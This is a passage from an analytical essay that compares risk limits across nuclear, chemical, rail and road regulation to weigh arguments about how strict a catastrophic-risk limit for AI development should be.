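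But the conversion does not always favour people who want a strict limit for AI. If 400 reactors each just met the nuclear guideline, the yearly chance of a large release somewhere would be about 4 in 10,000, which is 400 times the figure for one reactor. The yearly chance of an AI disaster anywhere in the world should be compared with this combined figure. Russell compares the risk from all AI with a meltdown figure for a single plant. His limit would need another justification for the factor of 400, such as how much worse extinction is than a meltdown.

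### Why the strictest judgement may overshoot

Even if every standard used the same unit, regulators would still disagree, and some of their disagreements must come from error. Suppose ten regulators all try to find the same right tolerance, and their errors are random, independent, and as likely to be lax as strict. A typical error is a factor of ten (formally, the errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude).

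Errors in opposite directions tend to cancel, so the average of the ten tolerances will usually be within a factor of about two of the right one. But the strictest tolerance is probably the strictest partly because of its error. The most extreme of ten draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations from the centre, so the strictest regulator will be about 35 times too strict (10 to the power 1.54). With twenty regulators, the distance is 1.87 standard deviations, and the strictest is about 74 times too strict. Someone who consulted ten more regulators would therefore recommend a standard about twice as strict without having learned anything about the danger.

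Real limits vary more than this. For 1,000 deaths, the six limits in the table have a standard deviation of about two orders of magnitude. If all of that variation were error, the strictest of six would on average be about 340 times too strict. The true figure is presumably lower, because some of the variation comes from differences in what the limits cover, and some may reflect good reasons for treating the activities differently.

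The calculation changes if regulators share a bias towards laxity. Lobbying might make them all more lenient, for example, or they might all neglect unlikely disasters in the way Lipsitch, Evans and Cotton-Barratt described. The strictest regulator's error then offsets some of the bias.

| Shared bias | Strictest of ten | Strictest of twenty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35 times too strict | 74 times too strict |
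| 10 times too lax | 3.5 times too strict | 7 times too strict |
| 35 times too lax | About right | 2 times too strict |
| 100 times too lax | 3 times too lax | 1.4 times too lax |

With ten regulators, the strictest limit is on average closer to the right tolerance than the typical limit once the shared bias exceeds a factor of about six. This is a reasonable defence of the inconsistency argument, but only if its supporters can show that the bias is that large. They cannot infer its size from the spread of the limits, because a shared bias moves all of them equally. They need other evidence, such as the history of each rule or a comparison with what the public would choose if it understood the risk.

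Regulators often copy one another, so ten standards may reflect fewer than ten independent judgements. If they reflected only three, the strictest would be about 7 times too strict instead of 35. But copying also spreads errors, which makes a shared bias more likely and harder to notice.

A regulator who knew the size of the bias would still do better to tighten the average standard by that amount than to adopt the strictest one. In the example with ten regulators, the corrected average would typically be wrong by a factor of two, while the strictest standard would still vary by a factor of about four from one set of regulators to the next. A regulator who thinks it worse to be too lax than too strict could also add a safety margin to the average. The size of that margin would depend on how bad a disaster would be, rather than on how many regimes someone happened to survey.

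A supporter of the nuclear standard can avoid the problem by choosing nuclear power for some reason other than its strictness. If reactors are the existing technology most like AI in the relevant respects, their standard is a single judgement that could err in either direction. The direction of the error is predictable only when someone compares the risk limits first and picks the lowest.

### One in a million as a convention

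The one-in-a-million threshold for cancer risk shows how a number can become a standard without anyone having worked out that it is the right one. Kathryn Kelly, a toxicology consultant who thought the threshold wasted billions of dollars, traced its origin. In *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), she describes telephoning federal agencies, environmental groups and law firms to ask where it came from. None of the officials at agencies that used the number knew. Guesses included the chance of being hit by lightning and the appeal of the phrase itself.

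Kelly's account begins in 1959, when traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in American cranberries just before Thanksgiving and the scare nearly ruined the industry. The government asked the National Cancer Institute to help decide what levels of such substances were safe. Two of its scientists, Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan, had to define safety in order to work out how many laboratory animals a safety test would need. Mantel and Bryan (1961) defined "virtual safety" as a 1 in 100 million chance of cancer but did not derive the figure from anything, and Kelly reports that Mantel later explained, "We just pulled it out of a hat."

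The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the idea to solve a legal problem. Farmers were giving cattle a growth drug that could cause cancer, and the law allowed such drugs only if they left no residue in food. No test can detect an infinitely small residue, so the agency had to decide how sensitive a test must be. According to *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*, an article named after the clause that banned the residues, the agency reasoned that some cancer risks are too small to worry about, so a test need only detect residues that pose a greater risk.

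In 1973 the FDA proposed Mantel and Bryan's figure of 1 in 100 million, but its final rule in 1977 used a lifetime risk of 1 in a million. According to the notes *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" rulemakings, 1973 → 1977 → 1979*, the agency justified this figure by calling a risk of that size "of insignificant public health concern" and comparing it with the yearly risk of dying in a motor accident, then about 1 in 4,000. That comparison supports a small number, but it would have supported 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million just as well.

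The FDA called its threshold "essentially zero" and said it was not a definition of acceptable risk, but other agencies later used it as one. Kelly compares this to a regulator who cannot measure whether a car is completely still, so treats one mile an hour as stationary, and then finds that everyone has adopted it as the motorway speed limit. The 1990 US hazardous waste cleanup rules used 1 in a million as a "point of departure" but generally allowed risks of up to 1 in 10,000. Kelly also cites a study of 132 federal decisions, which found that regulators in practice tolerated a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

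Kelly thinks officials applied the strict number where the public was most afraid, not where the danger was greatest. Science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked hazardous waste near the bottom of their list of actual risks, although it was near the top of the agency's priorities. This is a problem for the inconsistency argument, which assumes that the strictest regimes show what a society demands when it considers a risk properly, because a strict rule may instead reflect fear. However, hazardous waste is only one case, and Kelly's findings do not show that the nuclear guideline was also arbitrary. That guideline has a separate history and uses the same number for a different quantity, the yearly frequency of an accident at one reactor.

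### Whether any threshold has a principled basis

The legal scholar Matthew Adler raised a more general doubt in *Why De Minimis?* (2007). The article examined de minimis rules, which make a decision depend on whether the probability of some outcome is above or below a low threshold. Its examples include the EPA's one-in-a-million threshold for cancer from air pollution, the NRC's health objective, and a workplace cancer threshold roughly a thousand times looser than the EPA's.

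Adler argues that such thresholds have no basis in ideal moral theory, which describes how perfectly rational and well-motivated people should decide. The argument covers theories that judge actions by their consequences and several that do not. A one-in-a-million risk looks negligible to one person, but if 300 million people face it, about 300 of them will probably die. Under a theory that judges actions by their consequences, a perfectly rational official who could prevent those deaths for a few dollars would do so, even if each person's risk was below a threshold.

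Adler accepts that a threshold might be justified as a rule of thumb that saves effort for officials with limited time. But nobody has explained how to tell which rules of thumb save enough effort to be worth the mistakes they cause. A threshold might also be defended on the grounds that officials and companies sometimes break moral rules, and a sharp line makes violations easier to detect. Adler doubts this works for probabilities, because checking whether someone has met the threshold requires a risk assessment that experts can dispute. This problem is worse for AI, where risk estimates are even less reliable.

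These doubts apply to lax thresholds as much as to strict ones. If one in a million is arbitrary, so is one in 10,000, and an AI company could not justify choosing the looser number by pointing out that the stricter one had no principled basis. Adler's argument counts against copying any number without asking what it would achieve.

Defenders of thresholds can also reply that a convention's exact value may be arbitrary and still fall within a defensible range. No theory shows that the speed limit outside a school should be 20 miles an hour rather than 19 or 22, but 70 would clearly be wrong. The toxicologist Joseph Rodricks and his co-authors, whom Adler quotes, made a similar point about food additives. Regulators typically take the highest dose that causes no observed harm in animals and allow people a hundredth of it. A factor of 200 or 1,000 would be safer still. Rodricks and his co-authors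 called 100 "merely an accepted stopping point", but it is much better than no safety factor.

The strength of this reply depends on how wide the range is. The FDA's proposed and final thresholds differed by a factor of 100, as do the two ends of the range in the hazardous-waste rules. A range that wide can rule out a very dangerous technology, but it doesn't settle whether a developer should have to meet 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. The existence of a defensible range also gives no reason to start at its strict end. To justify starting there, a supporter of the strictest standard still has to argue that an AI disaster would be unusually severe, or that too much caution would do less harm than too little.

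## The case for loosening the strictest rules or equalising the cost of saving a life

An inconsistency between safety regimes can also be an argument against the strict ones. In the United States in the 1990s, controls on benzene cost about $17 million for each year of life they saved, according to economists' figures cited in *Risk Regulation* (Fraiberg and Trebilcock, 1998). By the same figures, mammograms cost about $17,000 for each year of life saved, a thousandth as much, yet 70% of women over fifty did not get them.

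Some people conclude from comparisons like this that the stricter regimes should be relaxed, which is known as levelling down. Others would loosen expensive rules and expand cheap protections until an extra dollar would save as many lives in one area as in any other. Either view gives a reason to doubt that AI should start with the strictest standard.

### Why the cost per life should be equal

Suppose the last life saved at nuclear plants costs $100 million and the last life saved by cancer screening costs $1 million. Moving $100 million from reactor safety to screening loses one life and saves about a hundred. As more money moves, the best opportunities in screening run out and each further cut to reactor safety loses more lives, until the two costs are equal and moving more money no longer saves lives on balance.

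The economist Kip Viscusi derives the same rule from the choices of a single person. In the model that Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, sets out, someone can buy a better chance of survival, π, either by spending more on health, h, or by taking a safer job, s, at a lower wage, w. The person does best when

1/π_h = −w_s/π_s = VSL

π_h is the gain in the chance of survival from one more dollar of health spending, so 1/π_h is the price of survival through health care. The middle term is the price of survival through a safer job, in wages given up. The two prices are equal because if one were lower, the person could get the same safety for less money by switching to it. Economists call this common price the value of a statistical life (VSL). Someone who would give up $700 a year to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death has a VSL of $7 million.

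Viscusi compares a regulation's cost per life saved with the value of a life inferred from workers' wages, and treats a large gap as a sign that society could spend its money better. This method assumes that people understand and choose the risks they face, which is often untrue of people who live near a chemical works. Viscusi also notes that people differ in how they trade money against risk, so the value may not suit everyone a policy affects.

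Equalising the cost of saving a life would not equalise risk. It would make activities very safe where safety is cheap and leave more risk where safety is expensive. The 100,000-fold gap between regulators' limits on large accidents therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either limit is wrong. To find out, a regulator would need to know what the next safety improvement would cost under each regime. This is a problem both for the inconsistency argument and for anyone who wants to relax a rule merely because its risk limit is low.

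The rule also gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. A regulator who prefers a steep F-N line would have to add that weight separately.

### How many lives reallocation could save

Tammy Tengs and John Graham of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis published the most famous estimate in *The Opportunity Costs of Haphazard Social Investments in Life-Saving* (1996). They gathered national figures on the costs and effects of 185 measures in medicine, injury prevention and the control of toxic substances, and asked experts how widely each was used. The measures cost about $21.4 billion a year and averted about 56,700 premature deaths. Tengs and Graham calculated that the same money, spent on the most cost-effective measures first, would avert about 60,200 more.

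An example in Tengs's summary for the NCPA, a free-market think tank, shows how moving a small sum between programmes can have a large effect. Phosphorus plants were spending $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions, which saved at most one life a decade, at a cost of $5.4 million per year of life saved. Screening black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved. Moving $45,000 from the plants to screening would add about 190 years of life among the children, compared with about three days if the plants spent the same sum on emission controls.

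The main dispute is over whether the money was being spent in the first place and so could be redirected. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, found that the EPA had implemented only 11 of the 90 environmental measures in the sample, although Tengs and Graham had treated most of them as at least partly in force. Tengs replied that companies might have adopted some of them without being required to.

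The study also supports levelling down less than people often suppose. By Heinzerling's account, more than half of the additional life-saving came from medicine and only about 5% from controlling toxic substances. Most of the gain therefore comes from extending cheap measures to people who lack them, which is closer to levelling up. Relaxing an expensive rule would pay for those measures only if someone collected the savings. A phosphorus plant that stopped controlling its emissions would keep the money, and the government would have to tax it before spending it on newborns. Moving resources among the EPA's own programmes would have produced less than 2% of the total gain.

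Anyone making a calculation of this kind must also decide how to count future deaths. Tengs and Graham counted years of life and discounted future years by 5% a year. At that rate, as Heinzerling points out, a billion deaths in 500 years' time count for less than one death today. Tengs defended discounting by arguing that without it, a society could always save more lives by investing its money and waiting. The choice makes little difference when comparing two kinds of sudden accident, but it makes an enormous difference to the risk of extinction if extinction is bad partly because future generations are lost.

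### How strict rules can leave hazards unregulated

Tengs and Graham took the list of possible measures as given. John Mendeloff, a policy analyst at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the strictness of standards affects how many hazards are regulated. He set out the argument in a 1981 article, *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, and later made it the subject of a book, *The dilemma of toxic substance regulation* (1988). The article starts with two American agencies, the EPA and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects people at work. Both had laws that called for very protective standards, but both had produced very few standards.

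Mendeloff saw several ways in which strict rules could lead agencies to issue fewer of them. An agency that wants the strictest standard a court will uphold needs a lot of evidence, so each rule takes years and occupies its best scientists. Industry also has more reason to sue over a costly rule. The only major OSHA rule that industry did not challenge in court was a 1977 standard for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, which did not require the lowest exposure that was technically possible. Officials may also prefer no rule to one that would close an industry. The EPA took almost three years to regulate vinyl chloride after scientists discovered that it caused cancer in people, partly because a literal reading of the law might have shut down the plants that used it.

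OSHA and the EPA both had long backlogs of hazards to regulate. OSHA had regulated 23 health hazards, 14 of them in a single proceeding that set no exposure limits, but its scientific advisers had recommended more than 30 further limits. The EPA had regulated four hazardous air pollutants and was studying 36 more chemicals, with no rule in prospect.

Mendeloff suggested that an agency might do more good by issuing five standards a year that each cut exposure by 50% than by issuing one that cut it by 95%. Suppose each of five chemicals kills 100 workers a year and deaths fall in proportion to exposure. The strict standard would save 95 lives a year, while the five looser ones would save 250. The looser standards would probably also cost less per life saved, because the last reductions in exposure are usually the most expensive. Cutting acrylonitrile from 20 parts per million to 2 cost an average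 of $3.5 million per cancer death averted, but Mendeloff thought the final step from 3 to 2 cost at least twice as much per death averted.

People who make the inconsistency argument blame lax regimes on neglect or lobbying, but Mendeloff argues that some hazards go unregulated because the rules for others are so demanding. If he is right, making every regime as strict as the strictest could leave even more hazards unregulated. An AI regulator that had to prove a one-in-a-million accident frequency for every system might examine a few famous models and never reach the rest.

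But Mendeloff admitted that the evidence for lost health benefits was much weaker than the conceptual argument. The trade also works only if the agency uses the time it saves to write more rules. He criticised the Reagan administration for wanting weaker standards while ignoring the need for more of them. He thought doubling or tripling the budgets for setting standards would probably achieve more than speeding up each rule. A legislature worried about slow AI regulation could likewise hire more inspectors and keep the strict limit.

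### Nuclear power and the fuels burned instead

Nuclear power is the obvious test of whether strict rules can cause deaths, because a country that builds fewer reactors usually burns more coal or gas. Kharecha and Hansen, in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013), estimated that nuclear plants prevented about 1.84 million deaths from 1971 to 2009. They assumed that fossil fuels, about 95% of them coal, would otherwise have supplied the electricity, and multiplied the output by the deaths each fuel causes per unit of electricity through accidents and air pollution.

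The table applies their death rates to a one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, producing about 7.9 terawatt-hours (7.9 billion kilowatt-hours) a year.

| Source | Deaths per terawatt-hour | Deaths a year for one reactor's output |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 28.67 | 226 |
| Natural gas | 2.82 | 22 |
| Nuclear | 0.074 | 0.6 |

The figures for coal and gas could be about four times too high or too low, but they allow a rough comparison with the American guideline of one large release per million reactor-years. Suppose a regulator loosened that guideline a hundredfold, to one per 10,000 reactor-years, and every large release killed 10,000 people. The change would add about one expected death per reactor-year. If it also led a utility to build a reactor instead of a coal plant, it would prevent about 225 deaths per reactor-year. A release would have to kill more than two million people before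 the looser limit did more harm than the coal plant. For a gas plant, the threshold is about 220,000 people. Compared with wind or solar power, the reactor's advantage would mostly disappear.

This counts only deaths, not evacuations or ruined land. It also assumes that the strict limit stops the reactor from being built. Kharecha and Hansen's total does not show whether that is true, because it counts lives saved by plants that ran under strict rules, not lives lost because other plants were never built.

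Germany closed ten of its seventeen reactors between the Fukushima accident in 2011 and 2017. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from power plants to predict what each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open. They estimated that the closures cut nuclear output by 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of the lost output, and gas and imports replaced much of the rest.

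The resulting air pollution killed more than 1,100 additional people a year, or about 21 for each terawatt-hour of nuclear power lost, which is reasonably close to Kharecha and Hansen's figure for coal. The estimated cost of these deaths was about half as much under a second method, based on readings from pollution monitors near the plants. The working paper put the total cost to society at $12 billion a year, while the version that Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha published in 2022 gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion. In both versions, the cost exceeds any plausible benefit from fewer accidents and less waste.

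However, the German government closed these reactors after mass protests, not because of a numerical safety limit, and the policy remained popular. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, while nobody can trace a particular death from air pollution to a particular power plant. The German case shows the harm that can come from acting on fear of one risk while ignoring another, but it offers little evidence on whether one in a million is too strict.

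The American case involves regulation more directly, but the size of regulation's effect is uncertain. In *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, Poberejsky and Gex (2024) compare the United States with a weighted combination of other countries and conclude that it could have had 200 more reactors without the political and regulatory response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. They then use patents to estimate how much more powerful reactors would have become, and calculate that nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths by 2020. In their scenario, nuclear plants supply about 94% of the grid's electricity.

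That depends on many favourable assumptions. Poberejsky and Gex acknowledge that before the Three Mile Island accident, electricity demand was growing too slowly to support all the planned reactors, costs were overrunning and utilities had begun cancelling projects. They cite earlier work that found 40% of reactor cancellations came before the accident. Safety rules may have contributed to the overruns, but nobody can attribute all the missing reactors, or all 2.3 million deaths, to an excessively strict risk tolerance.

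Competitors may also have helped to hold nuclear power back. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) reports that after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, campaign money from fossil-fuel companies became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power in the US Congress. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions became much more likely to speak against it. If such pressure influenced the rules, lobbying can make rules too strict as well as too lax, and strict rules are not reliable evidence of careful public judgement.

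Makarin and colleagues estimate that the slowdown in building nuclear plants after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, though they warn against taking the figure literally. They also found that democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors have more accidents. Obstacles to new plants can therefore make the nuclear industry itself less safe.

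Supporters of levelling up can accept most of this evidence and draw the opposite conclusion. The deaths in Germany came from coal smoke, and governments tolerated a level of harm from coal that they would never have accepted from a reactor. If governments had required coal plants to prevent those deaths or pay for them, nuclear power would have been more competitive without any change to its safety rules. Supporters can also point out that nuclear power's low death rate comes from strictly regulated plants, and that nobody knows how far it would rise under looser rules.

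### Reforms to the nuclear standard

Governments have begun to act on the view that nuclear regulation is too strict. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's rules. The order said the agency had tried to protect Americans from remote risks without enough regard for the cost of doing so. It set a maximum of 18 months for decisions on new reactors and a deadline of November 2026 for the final revised rules. It also told the NRC to reconsider the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose of radiation, however small, raises the risk of cancer in proportion to its size.

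Devanney, who writes in favour of nuclear power, calls for the government to abandon that model altogether. He argues that the body repairs damage from low doses, and that the model greatly exaggerates deaths, which leads regulators to treat every large release as intolerable. But he doesn't expect abandoning the model to be enough. Three Mile Island released very little radiation but led to $71 million in claims paid, so fear of lawsuits could still make a release intolerable to companies even if regulators came to tolerate one. He would replace lawsuits with fixed compensation based on each person's dose.

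In November 2025, the British government's Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, blamed complex and excessively cautious regulation for part of the high cost of British reactors. It made 47 recommendations, including a single commission to lead decisions that several regulators now share. It also wanted a more proportionate approach to deciding when a risk is low enough, which affects how ALARP works in practice.

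Critics of the American order, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, replied that fixed deadlines and White House pressure would undermine the NRC's independence. An accident under weaker oversight could also turn the public against nuclear power again, which would defeat the reform's purpose. In Britain, conservation groups objected mainly to proposals to loosen wildlife protections, which have little to do with how much risk of a reactor accident is tolerable.

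These reforms complicate using nuclear regulation as a benchmark for AI. If AI must meet whatever standard nuclear regulators currently apply, its limit could loosen because a government wants more electricity. The American order lists AI among the industries that new reactors should power, so AI's demand for electricity could help weaken the standard that AI would have to meet.

A standard can also loosen while its numerical limit stays the same. One of the NRC's health objectives concerns the cancer risk that a nuclear plant adds for people living nearby. If the agency decided that low doses cause fewer cancers than it had assumed, a plant could release more radiation and still meet the objective. This would correct an earlier overestimate if the new estimate were right, but otherwise it could expose neighbours to more risk than the objective allows. Either way, a revised estimate of the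 harm from radiation would give no reason to tolerate more risk from AI.

A supporter of the nuclear anchor could avoid this by choosing a fixed number, such as the 1986 guideline, but would then have to explain why that number is better than a later one. Being stricter is not enough to make it better. It would be simpler to defend the number directly, based on the severity of the harm or the cost of preventing it.

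### What a strict limit on AI might forgo

If AI could cure diseases or speed up science, a limit that delayed it might cause more deaths than it prevented, as in the nuclear case. US Vice President JD Vance made a political version of this argument at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, warning that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom went much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because everyone alive today will die of ageing or disease unless medicine improves greatly. Considering only the interests of people who already exist, he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. On that view, a risk limit of one in a million a year would be far too strict if meeting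 it required a long delay.

The argument's strength depends on how much risk a delay would remove. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent 1% of those deaths, each year of delay would result in 600,000 more deaths. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of extinction amounts to 8 million expected deaths a year, and a 1 in 100 million chance amounts to 80.

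| Reduction in the yearly chance of extinction | Expected lives saved a year | Time to make up for a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 million | 8 million | About 4 weeks |
| 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million | 720 | More than 800 years |

Delaying AI for a year to reduce the danger to Stuart Russell's limit would be well worth it if the danger is as high as his comparison implies, roughly 1 in 1,000 a year, but would do far more harm than good if the danger is already down to 1 in 10 million. The answer also depends on AI's benefits. If AI could prevent half of all deaths, then even starting from 1 in 1,000, the lower risk would take nearly four years to save as many lives as the delay lost, and Bostrom considers larger gains in lifespan than that. Counting the people who would never be born after an extinction greatly strengthens the case for delay.

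Someone can therefore believe that nuclear power is badly over-regulated and still want tight limits on AI. Comparing lives saved with lives lost leads to different answers for the two because the expected harm is so different. Equalising the cost of saving a life can even justify Russell's limit if reaching it requires money but no delay. Jarvis and colleagues value a statistical life in Germany at $7.9 million. At that value, cutting the yearly chance of extinction from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million would be worth up to about $5.7 billion a year.

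Supporters of the strict limit also argue that it need not delay most of AI's benefits. Russell's limit applies only to extinction, so a program that reads mammograms would not have to meet it. The limit would then hold back only the few systems powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. Bostrom's argument still applies to those systems, since he expects the largest medical gains to come from superintelligence. As Mendeloff's agencies found, a law that demands near-certainty can stall even when it covers few hazards. To keep the delay short, the regulator would need enough staff and a workable test of compliance.

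## The case that different risks deserve different standards

Much of the gap between safety regimes may be justified. Railways and roads differ in more than the number of people they kill, and a society that knew all the facts might still choose to tolerate more risk from one than from the other. If so, the difference needs no correction, whether by levelling up or levelling down, and the right standard for AI depends on what AI is like and what people could use instead of it.

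### Why people accept packages

In *Fallacies of risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that it is usually wrong to speak of accepting a risk in itself. People accept a package that contains the risk, the associated benefits and anything else that bears on the decision. For example, a patient who agrees to an operation accepts a small chance of dying under anaesthetic as part of a package that includes a likely cure, but would refuse the same risk if it brought no benefit.

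Hansson names ten fallacies that are common in public debates about risk. The first is the "sheer size" fallacy:

1. Society accepts X.
2. Y is a smaller risk than X.
3. Society should therefore accept Y.

Hansson holds that a comparison of risks can guide a decision directly only if the things compared are alternatives in that decision. One of his examples of a comparison that fails this test is telling people that they must accept exposure to a chemical because lightning is more likely to kill them. Nobody chooses between the chemical and the lightning, so the comparison doesn't help anyone decide about the chemical. A regulator considering a pesticide should compare it with other pesticides, or with ways of protecting crops without one.

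Hansson also counts the converse as a fallacy. It has the same structure, with rejection in place of acceptance:

1. Society rejects X.
2. Y is a larger risk than X.
3. Society should therefore reject Y.

Levelling up has this form: society tolerates only a tiny risk from nuclear reactors, AI poses a larger risk, so society should not tolerate AI until its risk is as small. The climate scientist Judith Curry, who reprinted parts of the essay *Fallacies of risk* in a blog post of the same name, adds that every fallacy on the list has a converse, so people on both sides of a dispute can commit such fallacies.

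People who want looser nuclear rules can commit the original version of the fallacy by arguing that society accepts coal and should therefore accept the smaller risk of nuclear power. But their comparison passes Hansson's test, because a utility can choose between a coal plant and a reactor. Comparing a reactor with an AI model fails the test because nobody chooses between the two.

### When the inference is valid

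A little algebra shows what is missing from the converse argument. Let b be the benefit of an activity, r the harm it can be expected to cause, and a the net benefit of the best alternative, all in the same unit. The activity is worth accepting if

b − r > a, or equivalently r < b − a

The quantity b − a is the activity's benefit over its best alternative, before counting its risk. This quantity differs between activities, so the tolerable level of risk does too. Suppose a pesticide would kill one person a year and has no benefit over a harmless alternative, while a vaccine would kill five people a year but prevent a thousand deaths that nothing else could prevent. A sensible regulator would reject the pesticide and approve the vaccine, even though the vaccine carries the larger risk.

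Rejecting X as too risky shows only that its risk outweighs its benefit over the best alternative. A riskier Y is also unacceptable if its benefit over its own best alternative is no greater than X's. This condition is most clearly met when X and Y do the same job equally well.

The inference is also valid when a society has a limit that applies whatever the benefits. If nobody may face a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 without agreeing to it, any larger risk imposed without consent is unacceptable. ONR's upper figure comes close to such a limit. The American guideline on large releases does not, because it is a goal for one technology.

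Neither argument for the strictest standard commits the fallacy when stated in full. The inconsistency argument includes the premise that no relevant difference justifies the whole gap, and the severity argument applies only "other things being equal". Both arguments depend heavily on these clauses, but people who compare AI with a reactor in an interview or a headline often leave them out. Hansson is best understood as asking them to defend the clause they omitted.

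Defending a strict standard for AI requires asking what the alternatives are. A country that turns down a reactor can usually get its electricity elsewhere, which helps explain why it can be strict. If narrower AI systems could provide most of the medical and scientific benefits of superintelligence, then the added benefit of superintelligence, b − a, would be small, and so would the tolerable risk. Nick Bostrom, who expects the largest medical gains to come from superintelligence itself, would say that b − a is enormous. Figures from the nuclear industry can't settle this disagreement, which is about what AI can do and how soon.

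Hansson also opposes uniform standards in general. In *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000), a talk he gave at a Swedish government conference, the fifth myth is that every sector of society should decide on safety measures by the same standards. He calls this the "technocratic dream". Road safety is linked to town planning, workplace safety to labour law, and breast cancer screening to how a country organises preventive medicine. A single calculation for all of them would ignore those links and, in his view, be incompatible with democracy as we know it.

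This objection is stronger against a central office that allocates every safety budget than against comparing standards. The link between road safety and town planning is a good reason for planners to take part in decisions about roads, but it doesn't explain why one industry's limit on large accidents should be far looser than another's.

### Reading acceptable risk from past decisions

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and four colleagues anticipated Hansson's point about packages in *Approaches to Acceptable Risk* (1980), which they wrote for the NRC. On their account, people choose the option that seems best overall, and its risk is acceptable only in the context of that choice. If a safer option appears at the same price, the old risk stops being acceptable, even though it has not grown. On this view, neither reactors nor anything else has a fixed level of acceptable risk.

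Fischhoff and his co-authors criticised a method they called bootstrapping, which uses past decisions to set standards for new technologies. Chauncey Starr's work on nuclear power is the classic example. The method assumes that society has reached roughly the right balance between risk and benefit through trial and error, so the risks people live with show what they find acceptable.

The risks people tolerated in the past are a doubtful guide to what they would accept now. They may have put up with a risk because nobody told them about it, because they could not afford anything safer, or because they lacked the political power to stop it. Their values may also have changed since. A standard based on past risks preserves whatever was unfair about the past and does not account for whether a better option was available.

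The critique applies to strict precedents as well as lax ones. An AI company that points to road deaths is bootstrapping, and so is a campaigner who points to the nuclear guideline. The campaigner can partly answer this by noting that regulators wrote the nuclear guideline deliberately, while nobody decided how many people should die on the roads. A deliberate decision is better evidence of what a society wants. But the regulators were deciding about reactors, which they were comparing with other sources of electricity.

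A regulator who gave up precedent would still not have an easy method. Fischhoff and colleagues also found serious faults in relying on experts' judgement and in formal methods such as cost-benefit analysis.

### Rail and road in Britain

*Risk, Fear, Blame, Shame and the Regulation of Public Safety* (2006), by the philosopher Jonathan Wolff, examines one of the best-known inconsistencies in detail. Its figures come from Britain in the early 2000s, when the official value of preventing one death was a little over £1 million.

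Wolff shows how employers were supposed to use this value. Suppose a type of machine kills 1 in 10,000 of its operators each year, and an employer has 1,000 operators. On average, one will die every ten years. A modification that halved the danger would save half a life over that time, so the employer would have to install it if it cost less than £500,000. Britain devised this approach for nuclear power stations and later applied it to railways, but not to roads.

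| | Railways | Roads |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year | About 6 passengers | About 3,500 people |
| Cost per life saved | £5 million to £20 million for a system already installed; close to £100 million for a proposed one | Perhaps a tenth of the railway cost |

The installed system cost about £585 million and made a train that passed a red light less likely to hit another. The proposed one, Automatic Train Protection, was meant to prevent trains from passing red lights at all, and would have cost at least £3.6 billion. At £1 million a life, it would have had to save 3,600 people to be worth the money. Even if it had prevented every passenger death, saving that many would have taken 600 years.

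Caution on the railways may even have caused deaths. After a broken rail derailed a train at Hatfield and killed four people, the industry imposed speed restrictions across the network. The timetable collapsed and passengers drove instead. According to one estimate, whose origin Wolff could not trace, this led to as many as five extra road deaths in the first month.

People usually conclude from such figures that current practice is irrational, because the same money could save more lives elsewhere. Wolff calls this the irrationality argument. He accepts the arithmetic but objects that a policy is irrational only in relation to a goal, and saving as many lives as possible may not be the only goal of safety policy.

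Part of the gap disappears when Automatic Train Protection's other expected benefits are counted. Most people who still defended the system did so because they expected it to improve the railway's performance and bring commercial benefits. Dividing its entire cost by the number of lives saved therefore makes safety look more expensive than it was.

### Cause, fear, blame and shame

Standard risk analysis has two variables, the hazard (such as death in a train crash) and its probability. Wolff adds a third, the cause. He imagines two derailments that are equally deadly and equally likely. Bad track maintenance causes one, and the other happens when a car bursts a tyre, breaks through a fence and lands on the line. The public would blame the railway for the first and might sympathise with it after the second. A regulator who looked only at hazard and probability would treat both accidents alike.

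Fear, blame and shame are responses to these variables, and each could justify spending more on trains than the death toll suggests.

If people fear train crashes more than car crashes, reducing that fear is itself a benefit. In one survey, members of the public guessed that about 99 rail passengers died each year, when the true figure was about 6. A government campaign to correct this mistake would be much cheaper than new signals, but Wolff doubts it would work, because information campaigns rarely change how people feel and the public distrusts almost everyone who might run one. He suspects that spending huge sums on nearly useless safety devices might be the cheapest way to reassure people.

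Blame is a reason to deal with some causes of death before others. A house fire can start because of a rodent gnawing through a wire, a careless electrician or an arsonist. A society might try to stop the arsonists first, even if free wiring checks would save more lives for the money. Governments seem to treat murder and terrorism in a similar way, since it is not obvious that a value of £1 million per life would justify what they spend on prevention. Wolff suggests that malice also makes danger harder to predict, and that people will pay to be rid of the uncertainty as well as the deaths.

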